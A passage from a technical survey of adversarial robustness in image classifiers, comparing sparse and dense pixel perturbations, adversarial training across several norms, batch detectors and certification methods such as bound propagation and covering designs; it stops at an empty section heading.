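Several of the study's figures show that its searches missed failures. On the ResNet, differential evolution found one-pixel failures for 24 percent of images, while CMA-ES found them for 12 percent. The 57 percent for CapsNet also comes from differential evolution, although the paper attributes the whole comparison to CMA-ES, which reached only 41 percent. For a network trained on smoothed images, the success rate fell from 16 percent with one pixel to 12 percent with three. The true rate can't fall, because a search that can change three pixels can also make any one-pixel change. A search that could change 127 pixels, an eighth of the picture, still found no failure for 12 of the 100 CapsNet images.

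Later searches are much stronger. The four searches in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* together left an ordinary CIFAR-10 network correct on 5.0 percent of images when five pixels could change, and on 0.1 percent when ten could. Kotyan and Vargas's few-pixel attack had failed on 27 and 15 percent of images at the same levels, on a different ordinary network. For dense noise of 8/255, RobustBench lists an ordinary network at 0.0 percent robust accuracy. At level 10, strong searches would therefore probably break nearly every image on the ResNet under both tests, and most of the 17 percent would disappear. A tester would have to use smaller budgets to find out whether the two kinds of noise break different images.

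The contrast on adversarially trained networks has held up better. The next table covers five classifiers trained on dense noise, and combines RobustBench's dense results with the sparse results of the four searches. The figures are the percentages of images each classifier still labels correctly. The sparse ones come from 1,000 or 2,000 test images.

| Classifier | No attack | Every entry by up to 8/255 | 20 pixels |
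|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 87.4 | 58.5 | 3.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 84.6 | 55.5 | 4.2 |
| WideResNet-28-10, first | 92.2 | 67.7 | 2.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10, second | 92.4 | 67.3 | 2.6 |
| XCiT-S12, a transformer | 90.1 | 56.1 | 7.4 |

Zhong and Liu found that an ordinary network had 0.0 percent accuracy when 20 pixels could change. Compared with ordinary networks, these five therefore gained 56 to 68 points on the dense test but only 3 to 7 points on the sparse test. The two classifiers with the best dense results also have the worst sparse results, so a buyer who saw only the dense results would learn almost nothing about the sparse ones.

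These results don't show which kind of noise is more dangerous, because one budget limits the number of pixels changed and the other limits the brightness change per pixel. Kotyan and Vargas introduced levels so that testers would compare equal amounts of change, but the levels do this only within one norm, not between norms. At level 10 on the ResNet, the mean ℓ2 norm was 343 for few-pixel perturbations and 65 for threshold perturbations, on a scale where white is 255. On CapsNet, the means were 360 and 185. Kotyan and Vargas also write that the level-1 threshold attack makes about 12 percent as much change as the one-pixel attack. That matches the ratio of the largest ℓ2 norms the two attacks allow, but the ratio of the mean norms in the paper is 20 to 23 percent.

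Different scores on the two tests also don't prove that the two kinds of noise exploit different weaknesses. Of the two linear classifiers with 3,072 weights, one failed only the dense test and the other only the sparse test, but both failed because contributions, small or large, added up in a weighted sum. Kotyan and Vargas's results do support their practical advice that a tester who cares about both kinds of noise has to run both tests, since passing one is poor evidence that a classifier would pass the other.

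### The argument against ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits

Kotyan and Vargas's second reason for choosing ℓ0 and ℓ∞ was that ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits can admit images that people no longer recognise. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 limit restricts the total change but not how an attack divides it among the pixels. As an example, they show an altered picture that they consider unrecognisable, although its ℓ2 distance from the original is 356, well below the 765 that they give as the largest ℓ2 norm of a one-pixel change.

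Both the preprint and the published version of *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* give 765 as the ℓ2 norm of turning one black pixel white, but that is the ℓ1 norm, 3 × 255. The ℓ2 norm is √3 × 255, or about 442. The counterexample still holds because the change that produces the unrecognisable picture has an ℓ2 norm of only 356, so any ℓ2 budget large enough to turn one black pixel white would also allow that picture.

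However, that point applies to large ℓ2 budgets, not to the ℓ2 norm in general. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is about 128 on this scale and would exclude the picture. A change with a norm of 356 also isn't always destructive. It could come from moving every entry by 6.4 brightness steps, or from moving 68 pixels by 25 steps in every channel, which could draw a faint shape. Kotyan and Vargas's own threshold attack can reach an ℓ2 norm of 554 at level 10.

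They also describe ℓ0 and ℓ∞ as limits on the spatial distribution of the noise, but neither depends on where in the image the changes are. A large enough budget under either can also alter the correct label, even when only a few pixels change. The only evidence for the argument is one pair of pictures, with no test of how people label them.

### Capping each change within a fixed ℓ1 budget

Few-pixel and threshold attacks sit at opposite ends of a range, and comparing them says little about the noise in between. In October 2026, Shirian and colleagues examined part of that range by making ℓ1 attacks spread their changes more and more widely. They kept the ℓ1 budget B fixed and added a cap c on each entry:

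|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_d| ≤ B, |δᵢ| ≤ c for every i, and x + δ stays between 0 and 1

A cap of 1 has no effect, because 1 is the full range of each entry. With the study's main CIFAR-10 budget of 4, an uncapped attack can use the whole budget on four entries. To use the same total, it must change at least 64 entries under a cap of 16/255 and at least 510 under a cap of 2/255.

After each step, the attack has to return to the set of perturbations that satisfy all three limits. Shirian and colleagues project to the nearest point in that set. The projection shrinks every change by λ, sets changes smaller than λ to zero, and then clips whatever still exceeds the cap or the pixel range. If the total change exceeds the budget B when λ = 0, a simple search raises λ until the total equals B.

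Suppose an attack proposes changes of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, with a total budget of 1, a cap of 0.4 on each change and enough room in the pixel range. Subtracting λ = 0.1 from each gives 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and clipping the first to 0.4 brings the total to 1. Without the cap, the projection would give about 0.67, 0.27, 0.07 and 0. Clipping that result to 0.4 would leave a total of about 0.73, so more than a quarter of the budget would go unused.

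The main tests covered 18 settings, with three attacks on each of six ordinary networks, two designs each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The attacks were the ℓ1 version of APGD, SLIDE, and FMN, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The ImageNet budget was 20. For each setting, the researchers tried caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 and chose the tightest that kept at least 95 percent of the uncapped attack's success.

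All 18 selected caps were 32/255 or lower, with a median of 8/255. The attacks kept a median of 97 percent of their uncapped success, but the selection rule required at least 95 percent, so the size of the caps is more informative. At those caps, peak change fell by a median of 80 percent and effective support rose by a median of 177 percent. When the requirement was 99 percent, the median cap rose to 32/255.

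A capped attack might look less concentrated only because it uses less of its budget. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues took each successful capped perturbation, measured its ℓ1 norm, and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with that norm as the budget. The table gives medians for APGD.

| | Peak change, capped | Peak change, uncapped | Effective support, capped | Effective support, uncapped |
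|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.063 | 0.306 | 90 | 37 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.016 | 0.457 | 1,770 | 215 |

The uncapped attack succeeded on 99 percent of these CIFAR-10 images and 97 percent of the ImageNet ones. So on most of them, the same total change can fool the network whether it is more concentrated or more evenly spread. A linear score would behave this way if many entries had weights almost as large as the largest, because moving part of the change to the entries with the next-largest weights would then reduce its effect only slightly.

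Spare budget probably helps as well. Doubling the ℓ1 budget made the selected cap tighter in 10 of the 18 settings and looser in none. An attack that needs only part of its budget can use some less effective entries.

### Clipping afterwards and the limits of the search

The capped attacks worked because the search could move its changes elsewhere. Shirian and colleagues also ran uncapped attacks on a CIFAR-10 network and clipped the finished perturbations to 16/255. APGD succeeded 47 percent of the time with this clipping and 92 percent when it respected the cap throughout the search. For FMN, the figures were 4 and 92 percent. FMN's low success after clipping is not surprising, because it stops just past the decision boundary and removing some of the change will usually move the image back across. A tester who only clipped would wrongly conclude that these attacks depend on large changes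 to individual pixels.

These attacks can miss failures too. Every capped perturbation is also valid without the cap, so tightening the cap can't raise the true success rate. But on an ImageNet transformer, APGD succeeded on 63.5 percent of images without a cap, 78.8 percent at 32/255 and 67.3 percent at the selected cap of 4/255. Its success rate at the selected cap was 106 percent of the uncapped rate but only 85 percent of its best rate at any cap. On ImageNet's ResNet-50, APGD with a looser cap of 64/255 beat the uncapped version by 4 percentage points after one run and 2 after five. Comparing against a weak uncapped search therefore understates how much the cap reduces the success rate.

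Six of the 18 settings use SLIDE. Their uncapped runs used SLIDE's original projection and their capped runs used the new one, so any difference in success could come from either the cap or the projection. Leaving these six out does not weaken the main finding, because the other 12 still keep a median of about 97 percent, and their largest selected cap is 16/255 instead of 32/255.

### Adversarially trained classifiers under the cap

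Results on adversarially trained classifiers varied much more. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on ℓ1 noise, the selected cap was 32/255 with APGD and 64/255 with SLIDE. For one trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise together, it was 64/255 with both attacks. Even without a cap, the attacks fooled these two classifiers on only about 8 to 13 percent of images, so they had little spare budget to make up for less effective entries.

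The study also included two XCiT transformers trained on ℓ∞ noise, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. On both, every cap reduced APGD's success by more than 5 percent. This fits the results for 20 pixels, where classifiers trained on dense noise remained vulnerable to large changes in a few places. For SLIDE, however, the selected caps were 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The caps therefore partly measure the attack rather than the classifier. SLIDE's results are also harder to interpret because of its change of projection.

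For ordinary networks, the cap study is evidence against a sharp divide between noise that relies on a few extreme values and noise that spreads its change more evenly. But it didn't test dense noise, since the capped CIFAR-10 perturbations still had an effective support of only about 90 of the 3,072 entries. Spreading a budget of 4 over the whole image would move each entry by a third of one brightness step, whereas the usual dense test moves each by up to eight steps and can use 24 times as much total change. The matched comparison also records only whether both perturbations fooled the network. The network could misclassify an image close to several decision boundaries under both perturbations for different reasons. Checking whether the reasons are the same would require comparing which wrong labels the perturbations produce and which internal features they disturb.

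## Whether training on one kind of noise protects against the other

Experiments with random noise gave an early reason to doubt that training on either dense or sparse noise protects a network against both. Such training should protect against both if the two kinds of noise fool the network through the same fault and the training repairs it.

### Random noise

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained networks from scratch on photographs from 16 everyday ImageNet categories, such as dog, car and chair. Before adding noise, they converted the pictures to greyscale and cut the contrast to 30 percent. For uniform noise, they shifted every pixel by a random amount, up to a limit between 0.03 and 0.9. For salt-and-pepper noise, they turned a random 10 to 95 percent of the pixels black or white.

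A network trained on uniform noise classified pictures with that noise more accurately than people did. But when tested on the other kind of noise, networks trained on only uniform or only salt-and-pepper noise scored close to the 6.25 percent expected from guessing. Training on more kinds of distortion hardly helped. Networks trained on eight kinds, with either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise left out, scored 11 to 14 percent on the missing noise, compared with more than 70 percent for a network trained on that noise.

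Five people classified the pictures with uniform noise, seeing each for a fifth of a second. As the noise increased, their accuracy fell much more slowly than that of three standard networks with no training on noise. With strong noise, one network answered "bottle" for almost every picture. The researchers did not test people on salt-and-pepper noise, but informal comparisons suggested that people would do about equally well on both.

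In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos and colleagues found that later networks trained on very large datasets did better. They came close to human accuracy on most kinds of distorted image, and the best ones exceeded it. The distortions included uniform noise but not salt-and-pepper noise.

The 2018 failure may have occurred because the two kinds of noise call for different remedies. Averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of the uniform noise, but a few black or white pixels can distort the average. Ignoring extreme values deals with those pixels but does little to reduce small errors across the image. Geirhos and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their salt-and-pepper noise also changed a much larger share of the pixels than a typical sparse attack does. Even the mildest level changed 10 percent of the pixels, while an attack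 on 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image changes 2 percent.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces random noise with the worst noise an attack can find. It looks for the network weights w that solve

min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y; w) ]

where y is the correct label of x and L is the training loss. For each batch of images, the trainer holds the weights fixed and runs an attack such as PGD to approximate the maximum. The trainer then holds the perturbed images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on them. With a 10-step attack, each batch needs about 11 times as many gradient computations as in ordinary training.

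The formula covers only perturbations in S, so it leaves out noise that matters if S is too small. If S is too large, the network may learn to ignore changes that alter the correct label.

With a linear score, training on one kind of noise can increase vulnerability to the other. Training against dense noise keeps the sum of the absolute weights small, but a few weights can still be large, so sparse noise on those pixels can change the score a lot. Training against ℓ1 noise keeps the largest absolute weight small, but many small weights can still add up to a large sum, which leaves the score vulnerable to dense noise.

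### A distribution that forces a trade-off

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that for some data no classifier can withstand both kinds of noise. Its example has two equally likely labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature, x₀, equals the label with probability p₀ and its opposite otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and mean η times the label, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

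If d is 10,000 and α is 2, η is 0.02. Each weak feature alone then predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but the sign of their sum matches the label 97.7 percent of the time.

The theorem allows an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, here 0.04, and an ℓ1 budget of 2. The dense attack shifts every weak feature by 0.04 towards the wrong label, so that together they look exactly as they would under that label. It leaves the strong feature unchanged because reversing it would take a change of 2. The sparse attack reverses the strong feature and leaves the weak ones unchanged, because shifting them all would take a total change of 400.

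| True label | Attack | Strong feature suggests | Weak features suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Dense | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | Sparse | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | Dense | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | Sparse | −1 | +1 |

The inputs in the top two rows have the same distribution, although their true labels differ. If a classifier labels such an input +1, it is right if the input came from the dense attack and wrong if it came from the sparse one. The same holds for the bottom two rows. The classifier's accuracies against the two attacks therefore add up to 100 percent, so on average it does no better than a program that always gives the same answer. If it scores 95 percent against one attack, it scores 5 percent against the other, and a better attack could only lower these figures.

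The sparse attack changes only one entry, so the same proof works for an ℓ0 budget of one entry if that entry can move by 2.

The theorem does not show that the same trade-off exists for photographs. It assumes that the data have only one strong feature and that the noise budgets are large enough to reverse each type of evidence completely. Tramèr and Boneh also describe parameter settings for the same distribution under which a non-linear classifier can withstand both attacks. They regard the example as a simple model of superficial patterns that networks may learn, and acknowledge that real data are much more complicated.

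### Training on both at once

Tramèr and Boneh tested whether a similar conflict arises in real networks by training some against attacks in one norm and others against attacks in several. Their "max" strategy runs an attack for each norm on every training image and trains on whichever perturbed image has the highest loss. Their "avg" strategy trains on all the perturbed images. Both require more computation with each added norm.

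The next table gives the percentage of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images that each network classified correctly. The ℓ∞ budget was 4/255, half the usual size, and the ℓ1 budget was about 7.8. The last column is the union accuracy, the share of images that the network classified correctly under every attack.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
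| ℓ∞ only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Avg | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Max | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Training on ℓ∞ noise gave little protection against ℓ1 noise. Kotyan and Vargas likewise found that dense training left a network just as vulnerable to changes in a few pixels. Training on ℓ1 noise, however, gave about three quarters as much protection against ℓ∞ noise as training on ℓ∞ noise did. The ℓ1 attack, SLIDE, changed between 0.5 and 20 percent of the entries (roughly 15 to 614) at each step, so the training noise may have been fairly spread out, which weakens this result as evidence about truly sparse training.

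If training on the two kinds of noise did not conflict, one network could match the best specialist for each norm, and its union accuracy could reach 66.2 percent. The max strategy fell about five points short. Both jointly trained networks had enough capacity to fit both kinds of noise on their training data, where they reached 100 percent accuracy, but what they learned did not fully carry over to new images.

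The gap was larger on MNIST, with budgets of 0.3 for ℓ∞, 10 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| ℓ1 only | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 only | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| Avg | 97.3 | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| Max | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

On MNIST, the specialists' results would allow a union accuracy of up to 71.8 percent, but the best joint network reached only 52.4 percent. Gradient masking accounts for part of this shortfall. Most MNIST pixels are black, and the ℓ∞-trained network had learned to respond strongly to a pixel only when its value exceeded 0.3. Dense noise of at most 0.3 can't push a black pixel past that threshold. A larger change can, but the strong response has no gradient at a black pixel, so a gradient search can't identify which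 pixels to raise.

That network classified 78.1 percent of images correctly under PGD with the ℓ2 budget, but 14.0 percent under an attack that uses no gradients. The jointly trained networks had learned the same thresholds. They withstood the gradient attacks used in training partly because the useful gradients were masked, so the MNIST gap reflects a weakness in the training method and possibly also a conflict between norms.

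An attacker can also combine the two kinds of noise, for instance by using half of each budget. For a linear score, a mixture can't change the score more than the stronger pure attack, because its effect is a weighted average of theirs. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with the max strategy, mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise lowered accuracy from 61.1 to 58.0 percent. Tramèr and Boneh treat this as agreement with the linear prediction, although the mixture was slightly stronger than the pure attacks.

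### Extreme norms and RAMP

Croce and Hein's extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT), published in 2022, takes less computation than running every attack. It trains only on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise, picking one at random each time and favouring the one that currently causes more errors.

The linear case shows why leaving out ℓ2 might be acceptable. Suppose the correct class leads by m, and no perturbation within an ℓ1 budget of ε₁ or an ℓ∞ budget of ε∞ can erase that lead, ignoring the limits on pixel values. Then every |wᵢ| is below m/ε₁, and the sum of the |wᵢ| is below m/ε∞. The sum of the squared weights is at most the largest |wᵢ| times the sum of the |wᵢ|, so the Euclidean length of w is below m/√(ε₁ε∞). No ℓ2 perturbation shorter than √(ε₁ε∞) can then change the answer, which for budgets of 12 and 8/255 means a length of about 0.61.

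RAMP, which Enyi Jiang and Gagandeep Singh published in 2024, perturbs the same image under different norms and penalises the network for giving the versions different scores. It also mixes in weight updates from training on unaltered images, to preserve accuracy on them.

*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to RAMP that reduces correlations between a network's weights. It compares the methods against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, using the same small network design for each. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly, and the first column gives the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets in that order.

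| Budgets | Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | E-AT | 87.2 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | Max | 85.6 | 72.1 | 63.6 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | RAMP | 86.3 | 73.3 | 64.9 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | RAMP with S2O | 87.1 | 73.6 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | E-AT | 83.5 | 41.0 | 25.5 | 52.9 | 25.5 |
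| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | Max | 74.6 | 42.9 | 35.7 | 50.3 | 35.6 |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | RAMP | 74.4 | 43.4 | 37.2 | 51.1 | 37.1 |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | RAMP with S2O | 74.9 | 43.4 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 37.5 |

Changing the budgets lowers RAMP's union accuracy by 22 points, far more than the gap between RAMP and the max strategy under either set of budgets. Union accuracy is therefore of little use without the budgets used to measure it. The gains from S2O are below one point and could come from ordinary differences between training runs.

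E-AT does badly when the ℓ2 budget is 1.5, more than twice the 0.61 that the linear argument covers. But the argument is only a rough guide, because with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 it covers ℓ2 noise only up to 0.31, yet E-AT does about as well as the other methods at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

In every row, the union accuracy is within 0.1 points of the lowest single-norm accuracy, so nearly every image that the network classified correctly under the hardest attack was also classified correctly under the other two. Tramèr and Boneh noticed a similar pattern in their own networks and suggested that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the noise.

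Some papers use "union" to mean something else. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains separate copies of a network on different norms and periodically averages their weights. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, it reports a "union" of 55.7 percent for a small CIFAR-10 network. That number is the average of 46.2 percent under ℓ∞ and 65.1 percent under ℓ2. The true union accuracy can't exceed the lower of the two, 46.2 percent.

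None of these figures covers ℓ0 noise. An ℓ1 budget of 12 allows full-range changes to all three channels of only four pixels, so a good score at that budget does not imply that a network would withstand changes to 20 pixels.

### Why training on sparse noise is harder

Adversarial training on ℓ0 noise takes a lot of compute because a good sparse attack needs many steps. Training on a one-step attack takes less, but the attack selects pixels poorly, and the network described earlier that was trained this way misclassified every image under stronger sparse attacks. This collapse, in which a network resists the training attack but not stronger ones, is called catastrophic overfitting.

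Zhong and colleagues found that the collapsed network classified 90.4 percent of images correctly after the one-step attack but only 77.5 percent of unaltered images. The attack uses the correct label to build its perturbation, so the network may have learned to infer the label from it. Starting from random noise often prevents this problem under other norms, but it didn't help here. Training with a larger pixel budget improved the choice of pixels somewhat, but it also made training unstable and lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

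The researchers trace much of the difficulty to an uneven loss surface. After a small change in the weights, the worst perturbation for an image can use completely different pixels, which abruptly changes the direction in which training should adjust the weights. Their bound on the size of this change grows with the distance between the old and new worst perturbations. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the ℓ2 distance between two allowed perturbations is at most 1 for ℓ2 noise, about 3.5 for ℓ∞, about 6.9 for ℓ1 and about 27 for ℓ0.

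Measurements of trained networks agree with this account. The loss surface curved more sharply for sparse noise than for the other three kinds, even when only one pixel could change. But the network trained on sparse noise was the only one in this comparison that had undergone catastrophic overfitting, so the overfitting may have caused some of the extra curvature instead of resulting from it.

The proposed remedy smooths the loss in two ways. Soft labels ask the network for, say, 90 percent confidence in the correct class instead of 100. A trade-off loss gives some weight to the unaltered image:

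(1 − α) · L(x) + α · max over δ of L(x + δ)

where α now sets the balance between the two terms. Zhong and colleagues prove that soft labels lower a bound on how fast the adversarial loss changes with the weights, and that the trade-off loss lowers a bound on how abruptly its gradient changes.

The researchers tested these ideas in several combinations. TRADES, an existing training method, uses both, with the network's prediction on the unaltered image as the soft label for the perturbed one. Another source of soft labels is a running average of the network's earlier predictions. They also tried adding random noise to the training images. The table gives accuracy, in percent, under the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble with 20 changed pixels. All the networks were trained on one-step attacks.

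| Loss | Alone | With averaged predictions | With averaged predictions and random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial loss | 0.0 | 29.3 | 43.8 |
| Trade-off loss | 2.6 | 30.3 | 39.2 |
| TRADES, usual attack | 31.0 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| TRADES, matching attack | 55.4 | 59.4 | 62.6 |

The "matching attack" looks for the perturbation that most changes the network's prediction, while the usual attack raises the ordinary loss. Soft labels did more to prevent the collapse than the trade-off loss, which was not enough on its own.

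The best one-step network reached 63.0 percent accuracy under attack after 50 minutes of training. A 20-step version with the same additions reached 65.5 percent after 5 hours and 22 minutes. Both classified about 82 percent of unaltered images correctly. Without the additions, 20-step TRADES reached 61.7 percent under attack and 89.8 percent on unaltered images.

The one-step network's robustness also seems to depend less on misleading gradients. The better version of Sparse-PGD left 67.2 percent of images correct and random search left 65.4 percent, a gap of about 2 points. On the original 20-step TRADES network, the gap was about 20 points. Stronger searches will probably lower the 63.0 percent somewhat, as they have for other networks trained on sparse noise. These comparisons used only sparse attacks, so they don't measure how well the networks would withstand dense noise.

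### Detecting noise instead of resisting it

Another approach is to flag suspicious images before acting on the classifier's answers. The detector in Zhou, Tian and colleagues' *USAD* (2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones. It measures how widely the features in the classifier's next-to-last layer are spread and how they respond to a little random noise. To set the alarm threshold, it repeatedly shuffles images between the two sets and recomputes the difference, which keeps the rate of false alarms at a chosen level.

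With batches of ten images, the detector flagged essentially every batch of images perturbed by up to 4/255. The reported attacks use ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits, so these results do not establish that it would also flag sparse noise. It might well do so, because it uses features rather than raw pixels, and large changes to a few pixels could disturb the same features. It may also flag harmless changes, such as a new camera, because it tests only whether a batch differs from the reference set.

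## Proving that no perturbation of a given kind succeeds

Stronger attacks keep lowering the robust accuracies that earlier ones measured, but a certificate settles the matter for one image. To produce one, a verifier (a program that looks for such proofs) tries to show that the correct class y stays ahead of every other class j throughout the perturbation set:

min over δ in S of [ s_y(x + δ) − s_j(x + δ) ] > 0

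Finding this minimum exactly is NP-complete for neural networks, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes. Many verifiers therefore compute a lower bound on it, which takes less computation. If the bound is positive, the image is certified; otherwise, the classifier may still be robust on that image.

### Carrying bounds through a network

Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, both 0.5, and dense noise can change each by up to 0.1. A neuron computes n = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4, and a ReLU turns this into r = max(0, n). The correct class leads by x₁ − r − 0.1, which is 0.3 on the original image.

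Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, tracks only the lowest and highest value at each step. Both pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so n lies between −0.2 and 0.4, and r between 0 and 0.4. The lead is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.1, which doesn't prove that it stays positive. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest x₁ with the highest r, but r reaches 0.4 only when x₁ is 0.6.

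Linear bound propagation avoids this by keeping track of how each value depends on the pixels. Between n = −0.2 and n = 0.4, the ReLU never rises above the straight line (2/3)(n + 0.2). Replacing r with this line gives

lead ≥ −x₁/3 + 2x₂/3 + 1/30

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, where it equals 0.1. The lead stays positive, so the image is certified.

If r had raised the lead instead of lowering it, the verifier would have needed a line below the ReLU. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 would do, but choosing one is not simple. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) found that tighter lines in one layer sometimes give looser bounds at the output. For deeper networks, verifiers repeat the replacement of units with lines layer by layer. CROWN, the framework in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), does this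 for smooth units such as the sigmoid as well as for ReLUs.

When the bound is inconclusive, a complete verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the verifier α-β-CROWN settled 175 of 200 cases in a benchmark of small ImageNet pictures, proving 137 and finding counterexamples for 38.

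### Covering the choices of pixels

The first difficulty with sparse noise is that bound propagation usually starts from a convex set, such as a box, and the ℓ0 set isn't convex. The smallest box around the ℓ0 set contains every possible image, since any pixel may be one of those that change. No useful classifier gives every image the same label, so a proof over this box must fail. A verifier could instead check a separate box for each choice of pixels, but there are about 16 billion ways to choose just four pixels of an MNIST image.

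*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) describes CoVerD, a verifier that reduces the number of boxes to check. If a classifier's answer stays the same however 34 particular pixels change, it also stays the same when only four of them change. CoVerD therefore checks larger groups of pixels that together contain every possible set of four.

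Suppose an image has seven pixels, numbered 1 to 7, and two may change. There are 21 possible pairs, and each is in one of these seven groups of three: 123, 146, 157, 247, 256, 345 and 367. Coverings this small come from finite geometry and exist only for certain numbers of points. CoVerD takes a covering with more points than the image has pixels and deletes the extras, which leaves groups of unequal size.

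Larger groups of pixels require fewer checks, but each check is more likely to fail. For one MNIST image and four changed pixels, CoVerD could use 292,561 groups averaging 34 pixels or 137,561 groups averaging 41. In a trial sample, linear bounds succeeded on 94 percent of groups of 34 but only 66 percent of groups of 41, so CoVerD chose the smaller groups. When a group failed, CoVerD split it into smaller groups that still covered every choice of four pixels from it. If a group of four still fails, an exact solver decides the case. The proof took 659,326 checks and 23.5 minutes on eight graphics cards.

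On average, CoVerD proved robustness to changes in four pixels 2.8 times faster than its predecessor, Calzone, and to changes in five pixels 5.1 times faster. It also completed some six-pixel proofs within 42 minutes.

### The convex hull of the sparse set

CoVerD treats each group as a box, which lets all 34 pixels change at once even though the noise can change only four. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) uses the four-pixel limit by replacing the ℓ0 set with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its hull, so the replacement doesn't loosen linear bounds.

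Let t be the number of pixels that may change. For a changed greyscale image, let uᵢ be the share of its available room that pixel i has used. A pixel that has moved halfway from its original value to white has uᵢ = 0.5, and so does one that has moved halfway to black. The theorem is that

hull = all images within the pixel range for which u₁ + u₂ + … + u_d ≤ t

The points that satisfy the condition on the sum form a polytope (a solid with flat faces) that resembles an ℓ1 ball stretched by a different amount in each direction. The hull is the part of this polytope that lies inside the pixel box.

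If an image has three pixels with values from −1 to 1, all starting at 0, and at most two can change, the ℓ0 set consists of three squares that cross at the centre. The pixel box is a cube, and the polytope is an octahedron whose six corners stick out of the cube. Their intersection, which is the convex hull of the ℓ0 set, is the cube with its eight corners cut off. The hull excludes (1, 1, 1) but contains (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), which is the average of (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). It therefore includes some points where all three pixels have changed.

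Suppose the image is (−0.3, 0, 0.65) and a neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 7x₃, which equals 3.95. Changing the first pixel can lower this value by at most 1.4, the second by 3, and the third by 11.55.

| Set | Largest reduction | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel box | 1.4 + 3 + 11.55 | −12 |
| ℓ0 set or its hull | 3 + 11.55 | −10.6 |
| Polytope alone | 2 × 11.55 | −19.15 |

Over the hull, the greatest reduction is the sum of the t largest contributions, as for any linear score under an ℓ0 budget. The polytope alone does not enforce the pixel range, so the whole allowance can go to one pixel, which gives t times the largest contribution. Here, that would move the third pixel to −2.65, far outside the range. In a small network containing this neuron, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen needed to prove that the output never falls below zero. The hull's lower bound of 0.05 proved this, but the box's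 bound of −1 and the polytope's bound were too loose. For colour images, the method first adds up each pixel's contributions across its channels.

The polytope does worse than its volume would suggest because a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner, and the polytope's corners extend far outside the pixel range while containing almost no volume. With 20 pixels, of which two may change, the polytope's volume exceeds the hull's by only about 0.002 percent, and the excess shrinks exponentially as pixels are added. Yet in tests on random groups of up to 200 pixels, the polytope did worse than the plain box when more than four pixels could change, although the box is vastly larger.

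Even the hull bound is rarely enough by itself. When any one pixel in the image could change, it proved 94 of 97 robust cases for a fully connected MNIST network, but none of 94 for the largest MNIST network and none of 61 for a CIFAR-10 network. The bound is exact for linear functions, so these failures must come from replacing the ReLUs with straight lines.

### Faster proofs

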